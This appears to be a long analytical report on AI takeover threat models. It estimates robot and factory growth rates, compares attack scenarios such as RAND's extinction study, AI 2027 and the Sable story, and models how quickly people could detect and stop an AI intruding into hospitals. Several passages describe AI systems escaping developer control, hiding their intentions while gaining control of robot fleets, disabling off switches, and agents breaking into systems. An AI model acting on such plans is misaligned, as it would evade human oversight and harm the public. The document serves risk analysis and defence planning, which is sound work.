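None of this delay is physical, and an attacker could skip much of it. A system that writes code for its own use does not need a colleague's approval or good reviews in an app store. It still has to test the code, but that often takes only seconds. The results are a poor guide to how long a superintelligence would take to write an attack program. They are more relevant to a plan that depends on people at several stages, because waiting for the slowest of them could cancel out most of the time saved by faster planning. Demirer and colleagues warn that their figures may not apply outside software. The share of work done by people may also shrink as agents take over more of the reviewing.

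### Estimating the hard part

Hardly anyone has tried to replace these analogies with a direct estimate. The research group Epoch AI makes this complaint in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026). People have thought hard about how capable AI might become, it argues, but rarely about how difficult it would be to develop a particular technology. It recommends a method with three steps:

1. Choose a technology and define it precisely.
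2. State the assumptions about AI, such as how many copies there are, how fast they work and what equipment they can control.
3. Estimate how long they would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

The researcher then changes the assumptions to see how much the answer depends on them. If 100 times as many copies barely shorten the estimate, physical work is the bottleneck. Epoch AI knows of only one public analysis of this kind, Damon Binder's study of how fast an economy with plenty of robot labor could expand its solar power.

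Epoch AI answers the objection that nobody can predict future technology by citing some early predictions that proved correct. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fueled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket reached space. Epoch AI admits that it picked cases that suit its argument. Tsiolkovsky also showed only that rockets could work, which is easier than estimating how long engineers would need to build one.

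A harder objection is that people can't predict what a much smarter mind would do. Epoch AI suggests starting with a billion AIs that only match the best human experts. If they could develop the technology within a few years, a billion smarter ones surely could too. If they couldn't, a superintelligence might still succeed, but people would at least know where the experts got stuck and could argue about whether more intelligence would help with that step.

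Publishing an estimate made with this method is riskier for weapons than for solar panels. A careful estimate of how long a weapon would take to develop has to describe how to develop it, and that description could help somebody do it. Governments and AI companies may have to make such estimates in private and publish only their assumptions and final figures, which outsiders would find hard to check.

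## How quickly could an AI build robots and factories of its own?

A superintelligence would not need robots of its own to mislead an air defense crew or cut off a hospital's records. But as Lee pointed out, it would need people to keep its computers running, which gives it a reason not to cause a collapse. With enough robots, it could do without those people and might survive a collapse.

### What an AI needs people for

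Electricity is the most urgent need. A data center's backup generators typically hold fuel for a few days at most, and someone has to deliver more.

The computers themselves would last longer. If 5% of servers failed each year (an invented figure), about 60% would still work after ten years without repairs (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). An AI that needed only some of its copies to keep running might therefore manage for years with one data center, a solar farm and a warehouse of spare parts. It would still need robots to replace pumps and batteries, but far fewer than running a whole economy would require. Making new chips would be much harder than this maintenance.

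### Five million arms

Factories worldwide had about 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9% more than the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR). They installed more than 600,000 that year. IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) puts the number in China at around 2 million. At 9% growth a year, the world's stock would double about every eight years.

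Most industrial robots are arms bolted to a factory floor, where they repeat programmed movements. An intruder who took over all of them could ruin many of the products they work on, such as car bodies, but couldn't use them to build a power station because they can't move to the construction site.

Robots that move around are less common. Manufacturers shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, including 117,000 for transport and logistics. They shipped only about 13,000 humanoids. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* describes companies moving humanoids from prototypes to real work, where the robots still have to match ordinary machines on speed, energy use and maintenance costs.

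Self-driving cars are further along. Waymo, the largest American operator, had about 2,500 robotaxis in late 2025, and they carry paying passengers without a driver. But nearly all factory and repair work requires touching things, whereas a car mainly has to avoid them.

### Is software the problem?

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that hardware is not holding robots back. His best evidence is remotely controlled machines. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote arms since the late 1940s, and surgeons now operate through robots. If a machine can do a job with a person at the controls, its motors and joints must be good enough for that job. Binder adds that amputees have farmed and welded with a split hook, which is just two rigid fingers worked by a cable.

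*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, mostly agrees and names control and cost as the main barriers. It compares the dexterity of general-purpose robots in March 2025 to that of an extremely drunk person. But a surgical robot controlled by a human can peel a quail egg without damaging the membrane inside.

Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a laboratory for robot safety, report that models trained on large collections of robot data still fail at handling tasks they haven't seen before. The more recent π0.5 can work in unfamiliar kitchens and bedrooms, but its training included data from many kinds of robots and examples that people labeled by hand. Alt and colleagues doubt that a very clever language model would simply solve robotics, because different jobs need different physical skills and AI systems would have to learn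 many of them in the real world.

Software is probably the main limit on what a single robot can do. That limit offers little protection, because a software improvement could reach every compatible robot within a day. Hardware still limits how many robots there are and how long they last. A remote operator can show that a robotic hand can tighten a bolt, but this doesn't show that the hand would last through a million repetitions.

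### Robots that build robots

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes how an AI-run industry might grow in three stages:

1. AI directs human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.
2. Robots replace the workers and build more robots and factories. With current physical technology, this industry could copy itself about once a year.
3. Nanotechnology takes over, which would require something like the machines Drexler imagined.

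The second stage assumes that AI can do all the thinking and that robots can do nearly all the manual work. Growth would then speed up because industry would no longer depend on a limited supply of human workers. An extra factory is of little use today without people to staff it, but a robot factory could also build the robots needed to run it. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes a similar loop for computing, in which robots mine materials and build chip plants, and the new chips run AI systems that design better robots.

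The first stage depends entirely on people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts a fairly gradual start for this reason, and Binder thinks factories might employ more people during the early boom. A hostile AI would have to keep all these workers cooperating for years.

### Doubling the economy every year

In his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder works out how fast such an industry could grow. He starts with US government tables that record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. For example, a steel mill needs machinery, and the machinery maker needs steel. He adds data on the equipment each industry uses and how fast it wears out, then calculates the fastest possible growth if the industries reinvest everything they produce.

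If g is the annual growth rate, the doubling time in years is ln 2 ÷ g, or about 0.69 ÷ g. The table shows how Binder's result changes as he adds more realistic conditions one at a time. The figures are for factories that run around the clock, with breaks for maintenance.

| Condition added | Growth rate per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Labor is free | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| Industry has to pay for robots and computing | 0.79 | 0.9 |
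| Mining and fossil fuels need twice as much equipment | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| Equipment and buildings take time to become useful | 0.59 | 1.2 |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 |

The cost of robots makes surprisingly little difference to the doubling time. Binder assumes each robot costs $30,000. A robot that replaces $30-an-hour labor day and night saves $720 a day and pays for itself in about six weeks. Full-size humanoids currently cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, but companies make them in small numbers. If robots and computing both cost ten times what Binder assumes, the doubling time in the second row rises from 0.9 years to 1.5.

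These growth rates are for an economy that already makes mostly machinery, metals and buildings. The American economy makes far more consumer goods and services, and would need time to shift its production. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that energy production would take about four years to double after full automation, and about two more to double again. The number of robots would rise from almost none to more than 20 million by about the fourth year. As a check, he cites a 2025 estimate by Epoch AI that factories could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand surged.

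Forethought's tenfold increase within a few years is much faster than Binder's estimate, partly because Binder assumes no new technology, while Forethought expects AI to make workers more productive. Neither estimate includes the time needed to develop AI and robots that can replace all human workers.

*How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) is a podcast interview with Binder. The person who reposted it thinks Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence about how likely it is. That seems right, because the tables record what steel mills buy, which can't show whether a robot will be able to repair a mill.

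### Solar panels like plastic sheeting

Of the important sectors, energy is the slowest to expand, so Binder also asks how fast it could grow with better technology. This is the solar study that Epoch AI singled out as a rare attempt at a direct estimate.

Today's solar panels take about a year to produce the energy used to make them, largely because they have to survive decades outdoors. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder designs a solar system that needs to last only one year. Its panels are thin plastic films, like the sheeting farmers lay over soil, which robots would roll out and staple to the ground. Cheap iron-air batteries would supply power at night.

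With batteries and a 1,000-kilometer power line, the system takes 0.90 megajoules to build for each watt it delivers on average. A watt delivers 0.0864 megajoules a day, so the system repays that energy in

0.90 ÷ 0.0864 ≈ 10.4 days

Binder then adds the energy needed to build the factories and the time everything takes, and gets a doubling time of 16 days. Across four versions of the design, the doubling time stays between about 10 days and a month, even if transport adds 12 days at every link in the supply chain.

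This is an upper limit on how fast energy production could grow, and the actual pace could be much slower. The design uses a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale. The batteries need a catalyst that lasts a year, but researchers have shown one working for only hundreds of hours. The system also requires plenty of robot labor from the start, so it doesn't show how the first robots would be made.

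Binder himself thinks that robots, vehicles and chips might be harder to speed up because their supply chains are longer. If solar power could double every month but robots only every year, the extra panels would soon have nothing useful to power.

### A thousand times as many robots

Ten doublings multiply a stock by 1,024, so thousandfold growth takes about ten doubling times. Suppose an AI starts with 10,000 capable general-purpose robots, somewhat fewer than the humanoids shipped in 2025.

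| Doubling time | Time to reach 320,000 robots | Time to reach 10 million robots |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 5 years | 10 years |
| Three months | 15 months | 2.5 years |
| One month | 5 months | 10 months |

Forethought and Binder expect a doubling time close to one year with current production methods. Three months would require much better methods. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* explores possible improvements, such as removing everything in a factory that only human workers need and using cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. Of the estimates here, only the one for Binder's solar design supports one month, and it covers only energy.

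Even in the fastest row, reaching 10 million robots takes ten months, which is longer than the hours to weeks allowed by the strong claim. By the halfway point there would be 320,000 robots, which would be fairly hard to miss. People would then have five months to react before the number reached 10 million if it doubled every month, or five years if it doubled every year.

### Mines, chip plants and permits

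Mining is probably not the biggest obstacle, since Binder notes that it makes up only about 1% of output, so even large cost increases would not slow growth much. Oil is an exception, because cheap reserves would run out once the economy had grown severalfold. Switching to solar or nuclear power at today's production costs would push the doubling time closer to two years. Opening a new mine can also take more than a decade, much of it for exploration and permits, so an AI trying to expand quickly would at first have to rely on existing mines and scrap metal.

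Chip plants are a more serious problem. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC took more than three years after breaking ground on its first Arizona plant to produce chips in volume. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, using parts from thousands of suppliers. Binder's tables group many kinds of machinery together, so a shortage of one irreplaceable machine might not show up in them.

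Advanced chips also take about three months to make. If the economy doubled every month, it would grow eightfold in that time, so the materials for each batch would have to come from an economy one eighth the size of the one that used the finished chips. An AI could partly avoid this constraint by stockpiling advanced chips and using older types in its robots.

Long construction times alone would not prevent fast growth. In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder tries an average delay of two years for buildings and six months for equipment. The growth rate falls to 0.46 per year, which still means doubling in about a year and a half. But he applies the same delays to every industry, which may understate the effect of one very slow industry that all the others need.

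Some jobs may also need people. Binder replies that if humans still had to do one task in 20, the economy could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because people could move from the other 19 tasks to that one. But 20-fold growth is about 4.3 doublings, and a thousandfold expansion takes about 10, so the expansion would run short of people less than halfway through unless robots learned the remaining tasks first. Binder thinks they probably would. He also assumes that people would be willing to move into those jobs, but they might refuse if they suspected what the robots were for.

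Binder argues that if a state banned robots, the factories would move to a neighboring state, and that some government would always accept them because the profits would be enormous. This answers Lee's objection about planning permission fairly well for a profitable industry that governments want, but not for an AI that has to build in secret. Satellites can see large factories, power companies notice large customers, and suppliers would wonder who was placing such large orders for motors.

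### Building in plain sight

A hostile AI might not need to build robots in secret, because companies already want to build them for profit. If the AI hid its intentions and companies put it in charge of designing and running the robots, it could end up controlling millions of them. Anyone could watch the factories being built, but the construction would not look like preparation for an attack.

Building the robots would take years, but they could then make an attack much faster. Once they were in homes, hospitals and power stations, the AI would not have to recruit anyone before it acted. If it could command many robots at once, the attack might take only hours. The same robots could keep its computers running afterward, provided they could already maintain the power supply.

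Stopping a fleet of robots might be slow. Alt and colleagues point out that it could mean sending people to many separate warehouses, hospitals and homes. A permanent network connection would let the owner switch the robots off remotely, but it could also give an intruder a way to control them. A simple off switch that works without the network would avoid this problem, but someone would have to be close enough to press it, and a robot with good enough hands might be able to disable it.

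Robots could also make the AI less dependent on people long before there were 10 million of them. If a few thousand could run several data centers and the power plants that supply them, an AI might survive a collapse that left it unable to make new chips for years. The total number of robots is therefore a poor guide to when an AI could survive a collapse it caused. A more useful measure would be how long a large data center and its power supply could run without people on site.

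## What do complete attack scenarios assume about time and human response?

Few published accounts follow an AI attack from its preparation to the human response, and most of those that do end in extinction. Killing everyone takes many steps that killing a thousand people doesn't, so these accounts can make mass casualties look harder to cause than they are. They are still useful because each has to include assumptions about how long the steps take and why nobody stops the attack.

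### RAND's search for an extinction

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, RAND scientist Michael Vermeer describes his team's 2025 study of extinction. The team considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would want to. They hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread, and then tried to disprove this with three cases. The conclusions below come from passages of the report quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

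| Case | Main obstacle to killing everyone | RAND's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Too many people live too far apart | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction |
| Pathogens | Some communities would isolate themselves | Could not rule extinction out |
| Deliberate global heating | Someone would have to make vast amounts of gas unnoticed | A true extinction threat, but AI's part in it was unclear |

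The nuclear scenario assumes an AI that could launch all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads. Even if it aimed them at the places with the most to burn, they would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs, and some people would probably survive.

Disease was harder to dismiss. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to rebuild the species. The team thought a deadlier attack was probably possible, but an AI would still have to find and kill the people who had hidden. By then, the power stations and data centers the AI depended on would have lost their staff.

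A few hundred megatons of greenhouse gases much more powerful than carbon dioxide could make the whole Earth uninhabitable, though ordinary carbon dioxide emissions would not. The world makes roughly 400 megatons of plastic each year, so an industry as big as the plastics industry would need about nine months to make 300 megatons of these gases, and one a hundredth of the size would need 75 years. Either would be very difficult to hide.

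The team concluded that an AI would fail to cause extinction unless it had all of the following:

1. The objective of causing extinction.
2. Control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants.
3. The ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing for long enough.
4. The ability to keep going without people to maintain it.

An attack that killed a thousand people would not need the first or fourth item, because the AI could have some other goal and would still have people to maintain it. The second and third would still matter, but on a much smaller scale. One chemical plant is easier to control than a worldwide industry, and a plan that takes weeks is easier to hide than one that takes decades.

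The study's reassuring findings about extinction therefore don't apply to mass casualties. A disease that killed all but 800,000 people would not count as extinction. Vermeer calls a nuclear war started by AI "cataclysmic", and RAND's most confident finding is only that some people would survive it. The study also sets no time limit, so it can't show whether any of the three attacks could happen quickly.

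Vermeer does not think the results justify stopping AI development. He recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and improving pandemic surveillance, all of which would help against any attacker.

### Rotterdam and London

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns about threats to human survival, thinks RAND asked how hard it is to kill everyone when it should have asked how hard it is to make everyone give up. Its reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), uses the bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940. The raid killed 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, with 9 million inhabitants, surrendered:

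1,150 ÷ 9,000,000 ≈ 0.013% of the population

The group argues that once an AI was in control, it could bring about extinction "by any means and over any timespan". A comment below the post adds that the AI would not need to hurry, because it would have billions of years.

This is a good objection to RAND's method. An AI that governed people could order some of them to do the physical work, and it would not have to hide. But Rotterdam is a poor guide to how many deaths it takes to gain that control. Britain did not surrender during the Blitz, although German bombing killed about 43,000 civilians there, roughly 0.09% of the population and seven times the Dutch share. German troops were already in the Netherlands, and the Germans were threatening to bomb Utrecht next. An AI that killed 1,150 people would still need something like an army, of robots or human collaborators, to occupy a country.

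The reply also weakens the case for a rapid attack. An AI that expected to take control peacefully would have less reason to start killing people while they could still fight back. But if it did use force, the first attack might be quick. The raid on Rotterdam took about 15 minutes and killed several times as many people as the strong claim requires.

The group also points out that RAND gave no reason why a superintelligence would limit itself to three methods. One reader replied that the post would have benefited from a concrete example of another method.

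### Robots first, then the attack

The most detailed example is *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues. Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and the team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They aimed to predict accurately, and they wrote two endings. The dates below follow the much darker one, called the "race" ending. OpenBrain is a fictional American company, and Agent-4 is its AI.

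| Date in the scenario | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2027 | AI becomes a better programmer than any human |
| September 2027 | OpenBrain finds signs that Agent-4 is working against it |
| October 2027 | A whistleblower tells the press, and the government steps in |
| December 2027 | AI becomes superintelligent |
| 2030 | Factories and solar panels spread for about three months |
| Mid-2030 | The AI attacks |

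In *AI 2027*, the AI attacks with biological weapons that spread unnoticed before they take effect. Most people then die within hours, and drones kill the survivors. The preparation takes far longer, with about two and a half years passing between the arrival of superintelligence and the attack. According to an outline of the scenario, the AI waits until it has enough robots, which the American government helps to build because it wants the industrial growth.

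This plot meets all four of RAND's conditions. The robots let the AI survive without people, and the drones kill anyone in hiding.

Kokotajlo and colleagues limit the pace of research even in this fast scenario. By September 2027, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are thinking 50 times faster than humans, which is like having 15 million researchers working at normal speed. Yet they make progress on AI only about 50 times faster, because they don't have enough computing power to run all their experiments.

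The industrial stage has less support. Forethought and Binder expect a doubling time of about a year with existing production methods. At that rate, 10,000 capable robots at the end of 2027 would become only about 57,000 by mid-2030. But human workers in converted factories could give the AI a much larger start. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts are much less certain after 2026.

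In AI 2027, people have evidence of the danger nearly three years before the deaths. In September 2027, the safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and bring back an older, less capable model. The company's leaders hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is only two months behind. People start with roughly the same evidence in both of the scenario's endings, but in the "slowdown" ending the United States combines its leading AI projects and brings in outside overseers.

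In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, expects AI to master hacking before it can produce biological weapons. He sees some hope in this order because governments would have to confront AI security early, and might already have rules in place by the time AI could produce such weapons.

So far, events have come in a less helpful order. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards against biological misuse more than a year before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. But it was concerned about AI helping human attackers, which takes much less capability than producing a weapon alone, so Alexander could still be right about the later stages.

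### Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares tell a different story in the second part of their book. SuperSummary's study guide, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recounts how a company called Galvanic finishes training a reasoning model named Sable in the near future. Sable escapes the company's control and gathers money, computers and human helpers. Later it causes a pandemic, which comes in several waves according to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario*, notes on a video version. As the population falls, survivors rely more and more on AI and robots, and Sable eventually no longer needs people.

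Sable causes mass deaths while it still depends on people, whereas the AI in *AI 2027* builds its robots first. An AI therefore would not necessarily have to spend years building a robot workforce before causing mass casualties.

Sable's preparation still includes a lot of physical work. Somebody has to handle the biological material and overcome the same laboratory barriers as in any other biological attack. A pandemic in several waves would also take months, although the first few hundred deaths could come within weeks. On the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they made Sable's expansion "especially slow and comprehensible" compared with other versions they find plausible.

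In Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario, the AI Sable is easiest to stop while it is still running on Galvanic's computers. They made the company fairly careful, to give Sable a challenge, but not careful enough to contain it. To stop Sable after it escapes, people would have to notice its money, rented computers or helpers.

No other AI in the story is as smart as Sable. Yudkowsky and Soares think this assumption is partly realistic, but it makes the humans' position much worse by removing a defense that people might have in reality. Hugging Face used AI to catch its intruders, and a company or government with a system close to Sable's level would have a better chance of finding Sable, provided that system stayed loyal.

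### Can anyone prove a story wrong?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* should be full of evidence that everyone would die, but that it instead offers vague theory, parables and a long story about Sable. The three run a company that wants to automate work with AI, so they have a financial interest in this debate, but their complaint still deserves an answer.

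Their title also calls such stories unfalsifiable, meaning that no observation could show them to be wrong. If an AI behaves well, a believer can say it is hiding its real aims. If biologists showed that Sable's pandemic was impossible, a believer could say a superintelligence would have found another way.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that the details are unlikely. In *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, they write that the story "isn't a prediction" and that a few plausible choices are enough to make any particular path improbable. For example, ten choices that each have a 70% chance of being right have about a 3% chance of all being right (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028). But they think the outcome is easier to predict than the path, because many paths lead to it. Alexander's *Book Review* also notes that the story comes with suitable warnings that it is only an example.

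The defense is reasonable but incomplete. If someone drops a glass bottle down a long flight of stone stairs, nobody can say which step will break it, but we know it will almost certainly break because we have seen plenty of broken bottles. Nobody has seen a superintelligence try to overthrow humanity, so Yudkowsky and Soares need some other reason to think that nearly all the paths end the same way. Lawfare's review counts this among three questions the book leaves open.

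The paths also have to differ in their hardest steps. In both *AI 2027* and the Sable story, an AI makes a working biological agent and gets enough robots to replace people, though in a different order. If either step is much harder than the writers think, both stories fail at the same point, and a third story that depends on that step would add very little.

*AI 2027* is easier to check because it gives dates, starting with a superhuman programmer in March 2027. But when Kokotajlo and colleagues published it, 2027 was only their single most likely year, and their medians were somewhat later. They have since updated their forecasts. They also think the progress described for 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years. A missed date in 2027 would therefore prove little. An accurate one would show only that they understood AI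 research, and would be almost no evidence about whether the attack in 2030 could work.

RAND's hypothesis, on the other side of the debate, is also very hard to test. Disproving it would take a scenario in which AI is "conclusively" an extinction threat, and no description of a future event can be conclusive. RAND's team still called the global heating case a potential falsification. The Existential Risk Observatory admits that calculations could do little to prove or disprove its own account of how humans might lose control.

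Estimating the probability of the whole scenario doesn't help much either. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collects estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of extinction or social collapse. The highest, 99.99%, comes from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gives 10 to 20%, but says anyone who offers such a figure is "just making a wild guess".

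People have already tested some of the individual steps in these scenarios. OpenAI's agents organized themselves without being told to, but AISI's agents failed to deceive a GitHub maintainer into accepting their code. A scenario is most useful for identifying which step to test next, but its ending is not evidence of how a real attack would turn out.

### Twenty-six dead in Los Angeles

RAND has also studied how officials might respond to an attack by AI agents. For *Infinite Potential* (2025), Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues ran a two-hour exercise four times, with each group playing the president's national security team. Across the four sessions, 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials.

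As the exercise begins, a cyberattack on driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. Nobody knows who is behind it. A week later in the story, participants learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through networks around the world and are taking over factories.

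Participants didn't know who had attacked, which made it hard to decide what to do. Those who suspected China wanted to prepare for a possible war over Taiwan. But if a rogue AI was responsible, they would need China's help to stop it from spreading through the world's networks, and they could hardly do both. They found some measures that made sense whoever the attacker was, such as isolating suspect data centers and strengthening the defenses of essential services.

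Participants were much less sure how to carry these out. They wanted to disconnect the most vulnerable equipment first, but had no detailed list of it. Private companies, some of them abroad, own most of the equipment, and turning off the wrong system could hurt the people who depend on it. Participants thought the government was poorly prepared to shut down selected systems, and they wanted off switches and manual backups built into the machines. One group realized that the AI might have compromised the phones and email they would use to organize the response.

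The participants also disagreed about what to tell the public. Some thought civilians should help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would smash equipment the country needed to recover.

RAND's designers wrote the 26 deaths and the week's delay into the scenario, so the exercise can't show that an AI could do this much damage. The death toll would not reach California's threshold of more than 50. The week's delay is realistic, however, since OpenAI needed nine days to realize that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, and it had far better records than a government would have of somebody else's AI.

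### Disconnecting it

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers what the United States could do if a dangerous AI had already spread around the world. He looks at three extreme measures:

- Nuclear explosions high above the Earth might damage the electronics an AI runs on. They would also damage the power grid that people need, and other countries could mistake them for a nuclear attack.
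- Shutting down the internet would require control over a great many organizations in different countries. It might slow the AI's spread without removing it, and people would have to finish the job with no internet of their own.
- Specialized software might hunt the AI down or take up the computing power it needs. Nobody knows whether this would work against a clever opponent, and the software might get out of control too.

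None of them looks reliable, and Vermeer concludes that governments need to plan together before a crisis and, above all, prevent one. He deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data center. He thinks they would probably be better than a high-altitude nuclear explosion if responders knew where the AI was.

Whether people can stop an AI therefore depends heavily on the stage at which they notice it. When an AI runs in one building, an electrician can stop it in minutes. AISI isolated its agents within an hour of an alert, but OpenAI took nine days to shut down all the relevant models on its own computers. Once copies are running on thousands of strangers' machines, nobody has a dependable way to remove them.

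Responders can sometimes limit deaths without finding the AI. After the NotPetya attack wiped out the shipping company Maersk's computers in 2017, its staff kept booking and moving cargo by hand. The company reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, and its chairman later said volume had fallen by only about 20% in the meantime. The ships and cranes still worked, and the staff knew the business well enough to run it without their usual computer systems. This would be much harder at a plant that had replaced its experienced workers with software.

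Disease requires a different response, which is quarantine. It can work within weeks, but only if people know that a disease is spreading. New Zealand confirmed its first case of Covid-19 on February 28, 2020, closed its border to most foreigners on March 19 and began a national lockdown six days later. It recorded 25 deaths that year. *AI 2027* rules out quarantine by assuming that the disease infects almost everyone without anybody noticing. An AI would have to ensure this without running a large trial on people, because a trial could reveal the plan.

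*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* discusses a RAND paper that is optimistic about protecting American infrastructure, even against a superintelligence. It points out that a defense that could stop a superintelligence would also stop a terrorist or a hostile state using the same AI. The hard part is designing a defense that works against an attacker much smarter than the designers.

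### Sixty days inside the hospitals

A hypothetical timeline shows how much early detection matters. Suppose an AI spends 60 days getting into 300 hospitals, five a day, and then disables all their computers at once. If 100,000 Medicare patients are in these hospitals at the time, there would be 770 to 1,200 extra deaths at the rates McGlave and colleagues found. The 60 days and the number of hospitals are invented.

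If nobody notices anything until the attack, the hospitals will know within minutes that their computers have stopped working, but that will be too late to prevent most of the harm. The death rates already include the effect of whatever staff at the attacked hospitals managed to do with paper records and borrowed equipment. Finding the AI nine days later would not restore the missing test results.

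People can prevent the full attack only if they notice the preparation and finish responding before it ends:

D + R < P

Here D is the number of days before somebody notices, R is the number of days needed to shut the attacker out, and P is the number of days the preparation takes. OpenAI's search for its own models suggests that R is nine days. If P is 60, somebody has to notice within about 50 days to shut the attacker out before the preparation ends.

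The table applies the detection delays of 2026 to this attack, under the pessimistic assumption that the AI keeps entering hospitals at the same rate until responders shut it out, and that it strikes just before they finish.

| Detection delay | Based on | Responders finish | Hospitals entered by then | Extra deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | AISI's agents | Day 12 | 60 | 154–240 |
| 5 days | Hugging Face's slowest estimate | Day 14 | 70 | 180–280 |
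| 9 days | OpenAI linking the attack to its agents | Day 18 | 90 | 231–360 |
| 12 weeks | Claude's break-ins, shortest estimate | Too late | 300 | 770–1,200 |

Noticing the attack after five days instead of 12 weeks would prevent more than three quarters of the deaths, but 180 to 280 people would still die. If responders then needed only two days instead of nine, the AI would have reached 35 hospitals by day seven, and 90 to 140 people would die. The number would be lower still if the AI stopped spreading as soon as someone discovered it, or if warned hospitals disconnected immediately.

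Attacking so many places also gives more people a chance to notice. If each hospital had an independent 2% chance of spotting the intruder as soon as it got in, the chance of at least one hospital noticing would be above 50% after 35 hospitals, or one week, and above 99% after all 300. Real hospitals often use the same software and security companies, so they might all miss the same intruder. A hospital that did notice would also have to realize that others were targets and warn them. Neither of the organizations that Anthropic reached had noticed Claude's break-ins, which suggests that even 2% could be too high in some cases.

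The same comparison gives very different results for other routes. A nuclear missile arrives within 30 minutes of launch, which leaves responders almost no time, so nearly all the protection has to come from safeguards that operate before launch. In *AI 2027*, people notice the danger almost three years before the attack, far more time than they need to switch off a model in OpenBrain's own data centers.

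But R includes the time it takes to decide to act. OpenAI's staff had traced an alarm to the right test two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and they let the test continue.
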